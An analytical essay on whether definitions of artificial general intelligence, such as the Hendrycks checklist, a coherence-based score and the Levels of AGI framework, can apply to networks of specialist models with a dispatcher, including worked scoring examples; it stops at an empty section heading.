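# Whether definitions of artificial general intelligence apply to systems of many models

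## Models, systems and networks: what might be called an AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, unlike a program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays. Beyond that there is no agreed definition, and the ones companies and researchers use differ on which abilities count, how well a machine has to perform and which humans to compare it with. Most of them set a standard for "a system" without defining what counts as one system. This caused no trouble while people pictured AGI as a single program. But many AI products now consist of several programs joined together, and some researchers expect general ability to appear first in a network of AI systems, none of which has it alone. If they are right, it matters a lot whether a definition of AGI can apply to a network.

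### Models, systems and harnesses

The basic part is the model, one trained set of weights that turns inputs into outputs. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and continues it. On its own it cannot open a file, search the web or recall yesterday's conversation. Other software has to do those things and add the results to the text the model reads next.

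Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, tried to define the boundary between an AI model and an AI system because the European Union's AI Act places different duties on providers of each, and the boundary is vague. After searching 896 papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, they traced most official definitions to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, whose successive revisions had blurred the boundary further. They proposed defining a model as its trained parameters and its architecture, which specifies how to compute with them. They defined a system as one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts.

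On this account, the model includes only components made of trained parameters, such as the weights. A database from which the product fetches documents belongs to the system, as does the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation). An AI agent, which works through a task over many steps by choosing actions and reading the results, always counts as a system.

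Under the scheme, a system may contain several models, and part of a system may itself be a system. An agent is therefore a system, and a company's fleet of connected agents may well be one too, because the definition sets no boundary on where a system ends. Sun and colleagues had no need to worry about this, since it does little harm when allocating legal duties. The parties can set their own boundaries as long as someone bears each obligation. The definition is less useful for deciding whether "the system" is an AGI.

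Dividing labour among parts does not always create many models. In a mixture-of-experts design, a routing mechanism inside the network sends each piece of input to a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. Sun and colleagues count the whole as one model because the router and experts produce a single output together and were not designed to run separately. Their criterion concerns how engineers built the network, not what it can do.

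The software around the model is called the harness. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives four conditions: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes; tools; management of what enters and leaves the model's context (the text it can take into account at one time); and some control, such as a limit or a check, that works even if the model does not follow instructions. In Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reduces the harness to context management, on the ground that everything a language model does depends on its context. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts all the code that is not the model, including code that starts further agents or switches between models. By that definition, one harness can contain several agents and models.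 To distinguish one kind of assembly from another, it is more useful to define the harness narrowly, as the software around a model that sets its tools, what it remembers between requests and how its context is managed.

In everyday usage, people ignore most of these distinctions, and a claim about what a "model" can do is quite often a claim about a system. Sun and colleagues point out that OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4. Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers product-level safety filters.

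### Five degrees of assembly

A model can be part of a larger assembly, which can itself be part of a larger one. The five degrees of assembly below are ordered from smallest to largest. They differ in who owns the parts and what distributes the work, though the boundaries between them are not sharp. The component that decides which part handles a task is called the dispatcher, and it may itself be a model.

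1. A model with tools and memory. There is one set of weights in one harness, as with Claude Code. The tools may do much of the work, but a single model makes all the choices that the harness leaves open.

2. A product that routes requests among models. GPT-5 had this form at its launch in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that picks between them by the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and any explicit request to think hard. Users saw one name. Each model could answer alone, so by the criterion of Sun and colleagues these are separate models within one system. OpenAI planned to merge them into one. Fortune (2025), reporting on the disappointed reception, asked whether multiple models would add up to AGI.

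3. A team of agents under one operator. The agents may be copies of one model with different instructions, or they may run on different models. One person or company sets the goal, and usually one agent hands out the work.

4. An open market of agents with many owners. No one sets a common goal, and agents buy work from one another. Ramesh (2026), in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, reported on a network where software agents settle small payments and build up reputations without human involvement. *Diagon* (2026) is an experimental version. Its agents receive tasks that they may not carry out themselves, so each has to post the job and choose among sealed bids from the others. At intervals the market removes the poorest agent and copies the richest.

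5. The same market with people filling the gaps. RentAHuman, a site where AI agents can hire people for physical errands, advertises more than 787,000 profiles. Semafor mentions an agent helping to run a convention that paid a person to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

Everything from degree two upward is an assembled network, in the sense that tasks can pass among several models or agents.

### Three families of definition

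Under a capability checklist, a system is an AGI if it has enough of the listed abilities or can do enough of the listed tasks. The items may be mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning, or particular tests.

An economic-substitution definition sets the threshold for AGI at doing most of the work that people are paid for.

A levels-of-AGI definition grades systems by how well and how broadly they perform, rather than setting a single threshold. A system can therefore reach a low grade of AGI long before a high one.

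The unit of a definition is the thing it is applied to, which could be a model, a product, a team of agents or an economy of agents.

### Patchwork AGI

In December 2025, Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI might first arrive as a network of agents that is generally capable as a group, though no agent in it is generally capable alone. They call this "patchwork AGI".

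Delegation lets a network of agents get around limits that bind each member, such as how much text it can take in at once, what its training covered and which tools its owner gave it. An agent passes a task to whichever agent is most skilled at it or has access to the right tool. If no agent is good enough, the network can break the task into pieces, restate it or assign several agents to work on it together. Agents need to be able to find and call on one another to do this, which is why Tomašev and colleagues think that shared communication standards may matter as much as the agents' skills.

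Agents that run on the same few models can still have a wide variety of skills, partly because of the harness, the software around a model. Builders fit the harness to one domain, which often makes the agent perform worse in others, so two agents with identical weights can end up with different specialties.

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the idea with a financial report. Agent A takes on the job and asks Agent B to collect the material, which B does by searching for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the market background to analyse trends. Agent A then summarises the results. Together, the four agents can produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone.

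This example illustrates delegation clearly, but it is weak evidence for the larger claim. B, C and D mostly contribute access to a search engine, a document parser and a place to run code. One agent with all three tools could do the whole job, and products like Claude Code already give a model web search, file access and code execution. The example would be more convincing if the agents differed in what they could do with the same tools.

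The economic argument does not depend on the example. The extra quality of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, seldom justifies its extra price, so businesses use cheaper models that are good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, Tomašev and colleagues expect that a specialised model might still undercut them a little. Demand then supports many specialised models, and developers work on routers and other ways of sending each task to the right one. GPT-5's launch design fits this argument, but OpenAI's plan to merge the models into one does not.

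Still, an argument from cost shows at most that there will be many specialists, not that general ability will come from them first. A single model could become generally capable while most customers kept buying something cheaper. To argue that general ability will come from specialists first, Tomašev and colleagues rely on the unevenness of individual models, and they say most models are limited to software tasks that take a person under three hours. That figure is out of date, since as of late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

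Tomašev and colleagues build on the economic picture to claim that AGI would be a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. They mean a mature, decentralised economy of agents in which people mainly orchestrate and verify. Full employment is a state of affairs in the same sense, because it is a condition of a whole economy. Such an AGI might have no clear moment of arrival, and they worry that nobody would notice it. They suggest looking for a network that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, across enough domains to meet a threshold for general intelligence, though they do not specify the threshold.

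Tomašev and colleagues concede that including people in the network arguably trivialises the idea, because a network that can call on skilled humans can do more or less anything skilled humans can do. They propose that such a network still qualifies, "in a weaker sense", if the agents set the objectives, coordinate the work and hire people only for narrow or physical jobs. This condition is hard to reconcile with the economy they describe elsewhere, in which orchestration is the humans' main role.

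### Drexler's AI services

Tomašev and colleagues cite a forerunner, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler objected to the habit of picturing advanced AI as one mind pursuing its own goals, and proposed looking at the services AI systems provide, such as translation or image recognition. Narrower services combine into broader ones, and some services coordinate others.

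Much of the case rests on human organisations. Companies already do things that no individual could, and they do it by dividing up knowledge. A chemist and a financial manager can train in parallel because neither needs much of what the other knows, and Drexler saw little to gain from merging their daily work in one head or one program. Machines showed the same tendency. In a mixture-of-experts translation system from 2017, the sub-networks came to specialise during training without anyone assigning them specialities. (Sun and colleagues would call that system one model, so division of labour can occur on either side of their line.)

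Drexler pictured all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together, and each service as a tile covering a region, with broader services as larger tiles. Handling a request means finding the tile nearest to it, and Drexler suggested that software could do this matching with the vector arithmetic that neural networks already use internally. If there is a gap between tiles, another kind of service builds a new service to fill it.

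Drexler's argument depends mostly on the ability to develop new services. He took general intelligence to require the capacity to learn an indefinitely broad range of things, which a fixed set of specialists lacks, however large it is. A set of services that can also develop new ones has that capacity, and Drexler concluded that such a set, if well integrated, would itself be general artificial intelligence, even without a single agent in charge. This requires more than pooling the skills that agents already have. Drexler also recommended services as a safer course than building AGI agents, whereas Tomašev and colleagues are mainly concerned about a network that nobody planned.

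Others have since taken up the idea. *Holos* (2026) presents a web-scale network of agents and calls collective intelligence arguably the more plausible route to AGI. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, argues that an "archipelago of experts" with no unifying principles could be a general intelligence, because human expertise is also largely a collection of narrow skills.

### One network, two verdicts

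Suppose a checklist requires ten abilities, and each of ten agents excels at a different one but is hopeless at the other nine. An examiner who tests the agents separately would fail all ten. If a dispatcher then sends each task to the right agent, an examiner who tests the combined system would pass it, even though no agent's weights or abilities have changed. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a recognition test built around this pattern, in which the whole system passes but its members fail individually, because a network whose members could each pass alone would be a group of AGIs rather than a patchwork.

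In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty in defining artificial superintelligence (ASI). They allow that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances working in parallel. To avoid having to separate individuals from collectives, they require an ASI to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. With a standard that high, the number of machines needed to meet it matters less. But they describe AGI as roughly as intelligent as one human being, and by that standard, whether something counts as AGI can depend on whether the examiner tested an agent or the network it belongs to.

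## Capability checklists applied to a network

One of the best-known capability checklists comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult", and turns that standard into a test scored from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

The test follows Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human mental abilities based on about a century of test results. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from it and give each 10% of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning (solving problems that no memorised method fits), working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. The weights are equal because nobody knows which abilities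 matter most in a machine. People who reason well on the spot tend to do well on other mental tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this may not hold for AI.

Each ability divides into smaller tasks worth a few points. A system can earn full marks in science by getting the top grade on American Advanced Placement school exams in two of three subjects. To test memory storage, the tester might introduce the system to some fictional people, give it 48 hours' worth of other experience, then open a new session and ask which one was the botanist. There is no official dataset, but anyone can run the tasks by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders may give different scores.

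Hendrycks and colleagues use one adult as the standard for comparison. They explicitly reject "a superhuman aggregate" of what all educated people know between them, because they want to measure human-level ability and not the output of an economy. This standard is easier for a network to meet, since matching one adult takes only competent specialists, while matching humanity's pooled skills would take world-class specialists in everything. The adult is somewhat idealised, as full marks for induction require a result in the top tenth of the population, so few real people would score 100%. The definition rules out pooling people's abilities but has no matching rule about pooling machines.

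Aguilera Briones (2026) compared definitions of AGI in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* and looked for what they leave unstated. A phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. Hendrycks and colleagues specify all three in some detail, but leave whoever runs the test to decide which machine is being tested.

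### What GPT-5's score measured

Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 57%. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 9 out of 10 for knowledge, and zero for memory storage.

These scores are out of date, but nobody seems to have replaced them. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still showed only those two systems, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), from November, used the old figures. The nearest thing to an update is Todd's informal guess, in *Do we already have AGI?*, that GPT-5.4 in an agentic harness would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory. Todd highly doubted that it would reach 100%.

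GPT-5 answered the questions in "Auto" mode, in which ChatGPT chooses how to handle each request. At launch, a router chose between GPT-5's fast and slow models, and smaller versions of each took over once a user reached the usage limit. Hendrycks and colleagues did not report which model answered which question. But they scored a product made up of a router and several models, so they have already applied the checklist to a small network.

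The network probably included models besides the ones the router chose between, and at least 8 of GPT-5's 57 points probably came from them: 4 for transcribing speech, 2 for its voice and 2 for generating images. According to OpenAI's developer pages *GPT-5* and *GPT-5 Chat*, the reasoning model and the chat version both take in text and images, put out only text and do not support audio. OpenAI offers a separate model for generating images, described in *GPT Image 1*, and GPT-5 can call image generation as a tool. Without those 8 points, the score would be 49%.

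Hendrycks and colleagues tested what a ChatGPT user would get, which their definition does not rule out. The arrangement was not unique to GPT-5. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Models* page still described all the latest models as taking text and images as input and producing text.

### Three specialists and a dispatcher

The parts of GPT-5 overlapped heavily, since either main model could answer most questions alone. A hypothetical network with no overlap is a harder case. Specialist A handles language, mathematics and reasoning, specialist B handles the senses and speed, and specialist C handles memory. A dispatcher sends each test item to one specialist.

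| Ability (10 points each) | A | B | C | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Speed | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Working memory | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
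| Memory retrieval | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | **38%** | **26%** | **26%** | **90%** |

Each specialist scores well below GPT-5, but the network scores far above it. The network still isn't an AGI, because the definition requires 100%. A fourth specialist that was faster and better at reasoning would bring it closer. With perfect dispatch, the network scores at least as high on each ability as its best member, so adding specialists can never lower the total. The network's score can rise without the network learning anything, which is one reason some researchers would rather measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills.

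The network's 90% score depends on the dispatcher. If the dispatcher sends one item in five to the wrong specialist, which then fails it, and these mistakes fall evenly across the test, the network keeps four fifths of its points and scores 72%. A dispatcher that picked among the three specialists at random would be right a third of the time, and the network would score 30%, which is worse than A working alone.

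The test probably overstates how well a dispatcher would sort requests from real users. Its items come in recognisable types, such as a sound clip to transcribe or a sum to work out, so even a crude program could sort most of them, while real requests are messier. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions to catch companies that have trained a model on the test, and this would also help to detect a dispatcher that has only learned the test's format.

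Adding up scores that the specialists earned separately is also a problem. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) argues that good evidence for each of two steps is not necessarily good evidence for the two steps combined. In one of Reynolds's examples, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts) because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. In the hypothetical network, B earned its 6 points for speed by reacting directly to a signal. Once B is part of the network, the dispatcher has to read the request first, and Hendrycks and colleagues count such delays against the system, so B could lose points without having changed. An examiner would therefore have to test the assembled network, and the 90% is only a prediction of its score.

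### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues object that a system can seem more general than it is by using a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say that the apparent generality breaks easily.

Their first example is using a very long context in place of long-term memory. A programmer can paste in an entire codebase at the start of every session, but this is expensive, and it stops working once a task has built up days or weeks of material. Their second example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search tool fetches documents for the model to read. Search can hide that a model recalls its own knowledge unreliably and has no memory of its past dealings with a user.

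If specialist A answers a question about last week by asking C, A is relying on a contortion, a workaround that hides a weakness. A still has no long-term memory of its own, and a score that credited it with C's memory would be misleading. But the network does have a memory, because C is part of it. An examiner can test this by telling the network something, closing the session, waiting, and asking again with internet search switched off. If the network answers correctly, it doesn't have the weakness that the contortion would hide. The objection therefore counts against the network only if one has already decided that A is the system being tested.

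The rules on outside tools raise the same difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues set them item by item, disabling search for common sense, memory storage and hallucinations but allowing it for current affairs, because a model with fixed weights could not know who won last month's election. For basic arithmetic they disable all tools. These rules assume that the examiner knows which parts belong to the system and which are tools. In a network, C is a tool external to A but is also part of the system being tested. The paper does not explain how to make this distinction, and Hendrycks and colleagues seem to have credited GPT-5 with images that another model drew.

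They also do not object to separate parts as such. They suggest that long-term memory might be a module, such as a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a trained model), that would keep adjusting the model's weights to absorb new experience. Accepting such a module while rejecting C merely for being a component seems inconsistent.

Still, an adapter is joined to its model much more closely than C is to A, because it affects everything the model does, whereas C contributes only when the dispatcher calls it. Some checklist items would expose the difference. In one, a user mentions a new weight, 160 pounds instead of 155, and a week's worth of experience later asks the system to work out their body mass index. A dispatcher that treated this only as arithmetic would send the request to A, which has no record of the new weight. In another, the system has to sign a user's formal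 emails in a particular way without being reminded. To pass these items, the network would have to check C for anything relevant before A starts work. A network could do this, but the simple dispatcher in the example doesn't.

### Engines and combined tasks

Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to a high-performance engine, whose horsepower depends on its weakest components. On this view, having nine excellent parts out of ten does not make a system nearly general. They say amnesia would severely limit an AI that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage. The invented network also scores 90%, but its lowest mark is 6 out of 10 for speed.

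The engine analogy is poorly suited to excluding networks, since an engine consists of separate parts, often from different manufacturers. The analogy requires that all the parts be present and work together. The second condition is harder for the invented network to meet, because its dispatcher uses only one of its three specialists at a time, whereas all the parts of an engine contribute to every turn of the shaft.

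This becomes a practical problem when a task needs several abilities at once. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the ten abilities depend on one another and that many of their items test combinations. Advanced mathematics needs mathematical ability and reasoning, and A has both. Recognising an image needs vision, which B has, and general knowledge, which A has. Understanding a film needs vision, hearing and working memory, which are split between B and C.

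One item involves showing the system *Avengers: Infinity War* and then asking whether a dwarf was taller than Thor. B can process the film but can't store it, while C can store information but can't process video. B could write a running description for C to store, but it would do so before the question was asked and might not mention anyone's height. A better network would let C store the images themselves or let B process the scene again.

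The combined tasks also show that the example is unrealistic. On the actual checklist, only 2 of the 10 points for working memory involve text alone. The rest require the system to remember and manipulate sounds, images, videos or combinations of them, so a blind and deaf specialist could not by itself earn the 8 points the example gives C. Real specialists would need overlapping abilities, and their scores would not divide so neatly into tens and zeros. The sharp contrast between the members' low scores and the network's high score therefore arises partly because the example treats the ten abilities as separable, which Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not.

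But this does not exclude networks in general either, only those that give each whole task to a single specialist and cannot share partial results. The agents in Tomašev and colleagues' financial-report example can share them, since each one works on what another has produced. Some forecasting questions about AGI explicitly rule out separate specialists, but Hendrycks and colleagues included no such clause.

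In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a more recent checklist from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose ten faculties of their own, including attention, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and social cognition. They compare a system with a sample of adults on each faculty and report a profile instead of a total. They note that modern systems have tools and may call other AI systems, and recommend testing "the system as a whole, including any built-in tools or modules". Their reasons are partly practical. Developers often don't disclose how their products work inside, the parts may be hard to separate, and a score for the model alone wouldn't show how the product will perform. They also point out that the human brain has modules.

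Burnell and colleagues admit that this makes the intelligence they attribute to a model depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. They also admit that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. Their partial remedy is to give the human participants the same tools. That works for a calculator or a search engine, but it is less clear what it would mean for a network whose "tool" is another AI model, because a person with access to the same model could have it answer many of the questions. The term "built-in" is also open to dispute when applied to an open market of agents, where nothing is built in and the membership changes from day to day.

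### The coherence-based measure

A simple average lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a general intelligence should be at least adequate at everything, and proposes a different way to combine the same ten scores. It uses the generalised mean, a family of averages that depends on a number *p*:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_{10}^p}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

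Here each *s* is a score from 0 to 1 on one ability. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, which is zero if any score is zero. At *p* = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. Fourati replaces any zero with one millionth so that the calculation always works, then averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

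GPT-5 scores about 24% on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7%. GPT-5's score is low mainly because it got zero for memory storage. Fourati argues that these lower figures are more realistic because they are similar to the models' results on hard reasoning benchmarks, such as the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% depending on the version. This is weak support, because the share of puzzles solved and an average of ten human abilities are different quantities, and with only two models the similarity could easily be a coincidence.

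The invented network does very well, even though Fourati describes the goal as an intelligence that works as a unified system. Its ten scores are six 1s, three 0.8s and a 0.6, which give a geometric mean of about 89%. The full measure, the average over all values of *p*, is also about 89%. Each specialist alone has a geometric mean of practically zero, and on the full measure A gets about 8% and B and C about 5% each. The formula uses only the scores, so it lowers the result for an uneven profile but doesn't account for how many separate parts produced it.

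If anything, the coherence-based score gives developers a stronger reason to assemble networks than the ordinary average does. Suppose a developer joined GPT-5 to a specialist model that was perfect at memory storage and could do nothing else. If the two worked together flawlessly, the ordinary average would rise from 57% to 67%, while the coherence-based score would rise from 24% to about 61%, because memory storage is the only area in which GPT-5 scores zero.

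Poor dispatch can sharply lower the coherence-based score, but only if the mistakes are concentrated. If the dispatcher loses one item in five evenly across the test, every ability falls by the same proportion, and the coherence-based score is still about 71%, against an ordinary average of 72%. If it fails only on memory retrieval, which it never recognises, the ordinary average is 82%, but the coherence-based score falls to roughly a third.

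## Levels of AGI applied to a network

Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name AGI for a score of 100%. A levels-of-AGI definition has no such threshold. The best-known one comes from Google DeepMind. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), usually known as the "Levels of AGI" paper, proposed rating systems on two scales. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given performance, and is graded only as narrow or general. The paper first appeared in 2023 and was revised in September 2025.

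| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
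| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

A system's level is the standard it meets on most tasks, so a Competent AGI may be superhuman at a few things and poor at a few others. The ratings date from September 2023, and models have improved greatly since then, so the table's empty cells don't reliably show which levels remain unreached in late 2026.

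Morris and colleagues also draw six principles from a review of nine earlier definitions. A definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. It should cover both generality and performance, and it should include metacognitive tasks (managing one's own thinking and learning) but not require physical ones. It should be based on what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. It should use tasks that people value in real life, and it should define stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

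### What the principles allow

The principle of focusing on capabilities rather than processes supports applying the definition to networks. Morris and colleagues use it to rule out consciousness and human-like thinking as requirements for AGI. It seems to rule out requirements about internal structure too, since whether one set of weights or twenty produced an answer is a fact about how the system works. But a capability has to belong to something, and the principle doesn't help decide what it belongs to.

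The principle about potential means that a network could qualify as an AGI in a laboratory, before it is deployed. But Morris and colleagues also ask for a demonstration that the system can do the tasks. The world's specialist programs therefore don't already amount to an AGI just because they could be connected. Someone would have to connect them and show that the resulting network can do the tasks.

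The quality of the connection affects the rating. Morris and colleagues put the image generator DALL-E 2 at Expert level in theory but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most people couldn't write the prompts that got the best out of it. A network's dispatcher is like those users. Since Morris and colleagues want tests that approximate performance in real use, an examiner should rate the network with its actual dispatcher.

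One example in the grid is a collective. Morris and colleagues list Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where businesses pay a crowd of people to do small online tasks, under "General Non-AI". The general system in that cell is the marketplace, not any one worker. This is weak evidence because they call the placement of examples approximate, and it is a bad precedent for patchwork AGI because every worker on the site is already generally intelligent. But they evidently did not assume that a general system must be a single mind.

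The same cell makes it hard to classify agents that hire people through sites like RentAHuman. Human-in-the-loop computing is at Level 0, where there is no AI, but these networks use AI to assign the work, so they don't fit any row of the grid.

### Knowing what the network cannot do

Metacognitive tasks are harder for a network. Morris and colleagues want an AGI benchmark to test whether a system can learn new skills, knows when to ask for help, and can model what people think. Knowing when to ask for help depends on predicting how well one will do.

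A network can be bad at telling its likely successes from its likely failures even if each of its members is good at it. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to test agents, includes a measure of this ability. It takes every pair of one success and one failure, and gives the percentage in which the agent was more confident about the success. Suppose two specialists attempt the same number of tasks and each succeeds on half. Specialist A reports 90% confidence before its successes and 80% before its failures, while B reports 60% and 50%. Each scores 100% when tested alone, but their pooled results score 75%, because A is more confident about its failures than B is about its successes. A dispatcher that always chose the more confident specialist would never choose B, even for tasks that only B could do.

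A dispatcher that kept a record of each specialist's results could correct for A's overconfidence, but improving the specialists' knowledge of their own fields would not. The network needs a way to track the limits of all its members. If a person does the dispatching, that person provides it. Morris and colleagues, who grade autonomy on a separate scale, would then probably class the specialists as consultants, which do substantial work but only when a human calls on them.

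What counts as asking for help also depends on the unit. When a law specialist passes a question to a tax specialist, that counts as asking for help for the law specialist but not for the network. The network asks for help only when it consults someone outside it, and to do that at the right moment it has to detect that none of its members can do the job.

### Who sets the human standard

Above Level 1, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, Morris and colleagues would count only people who are literate and fluent in English. The comparison group therefore changes with the task, so a system has to match translators at translation and accountants at accounting. Probably nobody alive performs as well as the median skilled adult in most fields. Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare a system with one well-educated adult.

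How far the human comparator is a pool of different people depends on the tasks. Nearly every adult can retell a conversation, so nearly every adult counts as skilled at it, and one ordinary person could meet the Competent standard on tasks like that. The comparator becomes a pool of different people only when the tasks are specialised. Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks open, so they did not settle how far their comparator is a pool.

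Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and equate this with Competent AGI, but the two standards differ. A Competent AGI has to match the median among people who can do a task, and the median human can't do some tasks, such as reading an X-ray or speaking Finnish. If the tasks include many like these, Competent AGI is a much harder standard to meet.

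In 2026, Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and two others who wrote the levels paper, proposed replacing the changing comparator with one representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would take the tests for all ten faculties. Some pooling remains, because they calculate a system's percentile separately for each faculty. They suggest that a system above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample, but it may outperform a different half on each faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, a system just above every median would beat only one person in 1,024 on all of them. Human abilities tend to be positively correlated, which raises the share, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair and normally distributed scores, it would be one person in eleven.

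If the standard is set by a pool of human specialists, a pool of machine specialists seems like the fairer comparison. No person can equal the translators, the accountants and the radiologists, so requiring this of one model asks more of it than any person can do. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks an AGI must resemble one human being, since the standard of Morris and colleagues doesn't describe a single person.

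But the pooled comparator removes a reason to exclude networks without giving a reason to include them, because the standard for scoring a performance doesn't determine who may compete. The organisers of a decathlon could score every event against specialists in that event and still turn away a team of ten.

The human specialists are not a very close match for the network, because each percentile comes from individuals doing one kind of task on their own. Suppose a task requires both Finnish and tax law. Few adults have both skills, so the sample would be tiny, and in practice a firm would give the job to a translator and a lawyer. If the network's members may share such a task, the natural comparison is with a human team.

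Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans used for comparison may use tools, including AI tools, and suggest that it depends on the task. For example, to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, one might compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, in which case the human benchmark is also a system, made up of a person and their tools.

### A twenty-first field

Suppose a network has twenty specialist models, each at the 90th percentile of skilled adults in one field, such as contract law or organic chemistry, and a dispatcher that always sends a task to the right model. The network would seem to be an Expert AGI on a test of those twenty fields, but that rating might not hold if the test added a field that none of the models covers, such as marine insurance.

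Morris and colleagues expect examiners to keep adding new tasks to a "living benchmark", because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do. They decline to set a pass mark. They think it will be very high but below 100%, and they mention 90% as an illustration. If the pass mark is 90% and every field has equal weight, the network is still an Expert AGI after failing one unfamiliar field, since it passes 20 fields out of 21, or 95%. It is still one after failing a second (91%), but not after failing a third (87%). As long as the network's membership stays fixed, an examiner who knows what the specialists can do needs to find only three fields that they can't.

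It also matters how ordinary the new field is. Morris and colleagues hold that a system isn't an AGI if it can't do tasks that people typically can, but that some failures are too specialised to matter in practice. Few people can price marine insurance, so failing at that might not disqualify the network. Being unable to plan a family holiday would count more heavily against it, and a network of professional specialists might well have ordinary gaps like that.

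The dispatcher could send the insurance task to the contract lawyer, which might produce a plausible but wrong answer. The network could instead detect that no member can do the task and refer it to a person, in which case it would fail at insurance but pass the test of knowing when to ask for help. Or several members could attempt it together, with the lawyer reading the policy and a statistician estimating the losses. The network would then need a way to check that their work was consistent, which having twenty specialists does not automatically provide. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes people's ability to recover from accumulating errors to this kind of monitoring, which can make up for being worse than a machine at the individual steps.

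Finally, the network could acquire the skill. One member might study insurance, or the network might train a twenty-first specialist, much as Drexler's services develop new services. Under the capabilities principle, the method shouldn't matter, because the network couldn't price marine insurance before and now it can. It's less clear that buying a ready-made specialist counts as learning. A company that hires a translator gains a skill, but we wouldn't normally say that the company has learned Finnish. To test for learning, an examiner could close the network to new members from outside, supply textbooks and old policies, and test it again a week later. The ban on outside members would be hard to enforce in an open market of agents, where members come and go.

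Morris and colleagues seem undecided about how much the result matters. They call metacognitive abilities prerequisites for generality and include learning new skills in the heading of the grid's general column, but they later leave open whether a system must always pass such tasks. Under the grid, a network that can't learn is a bundle of twenty Expert Narrow AIs if passing is required and could be an Expert AGI if it isn't, with no category in between.

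### Generality by degrees

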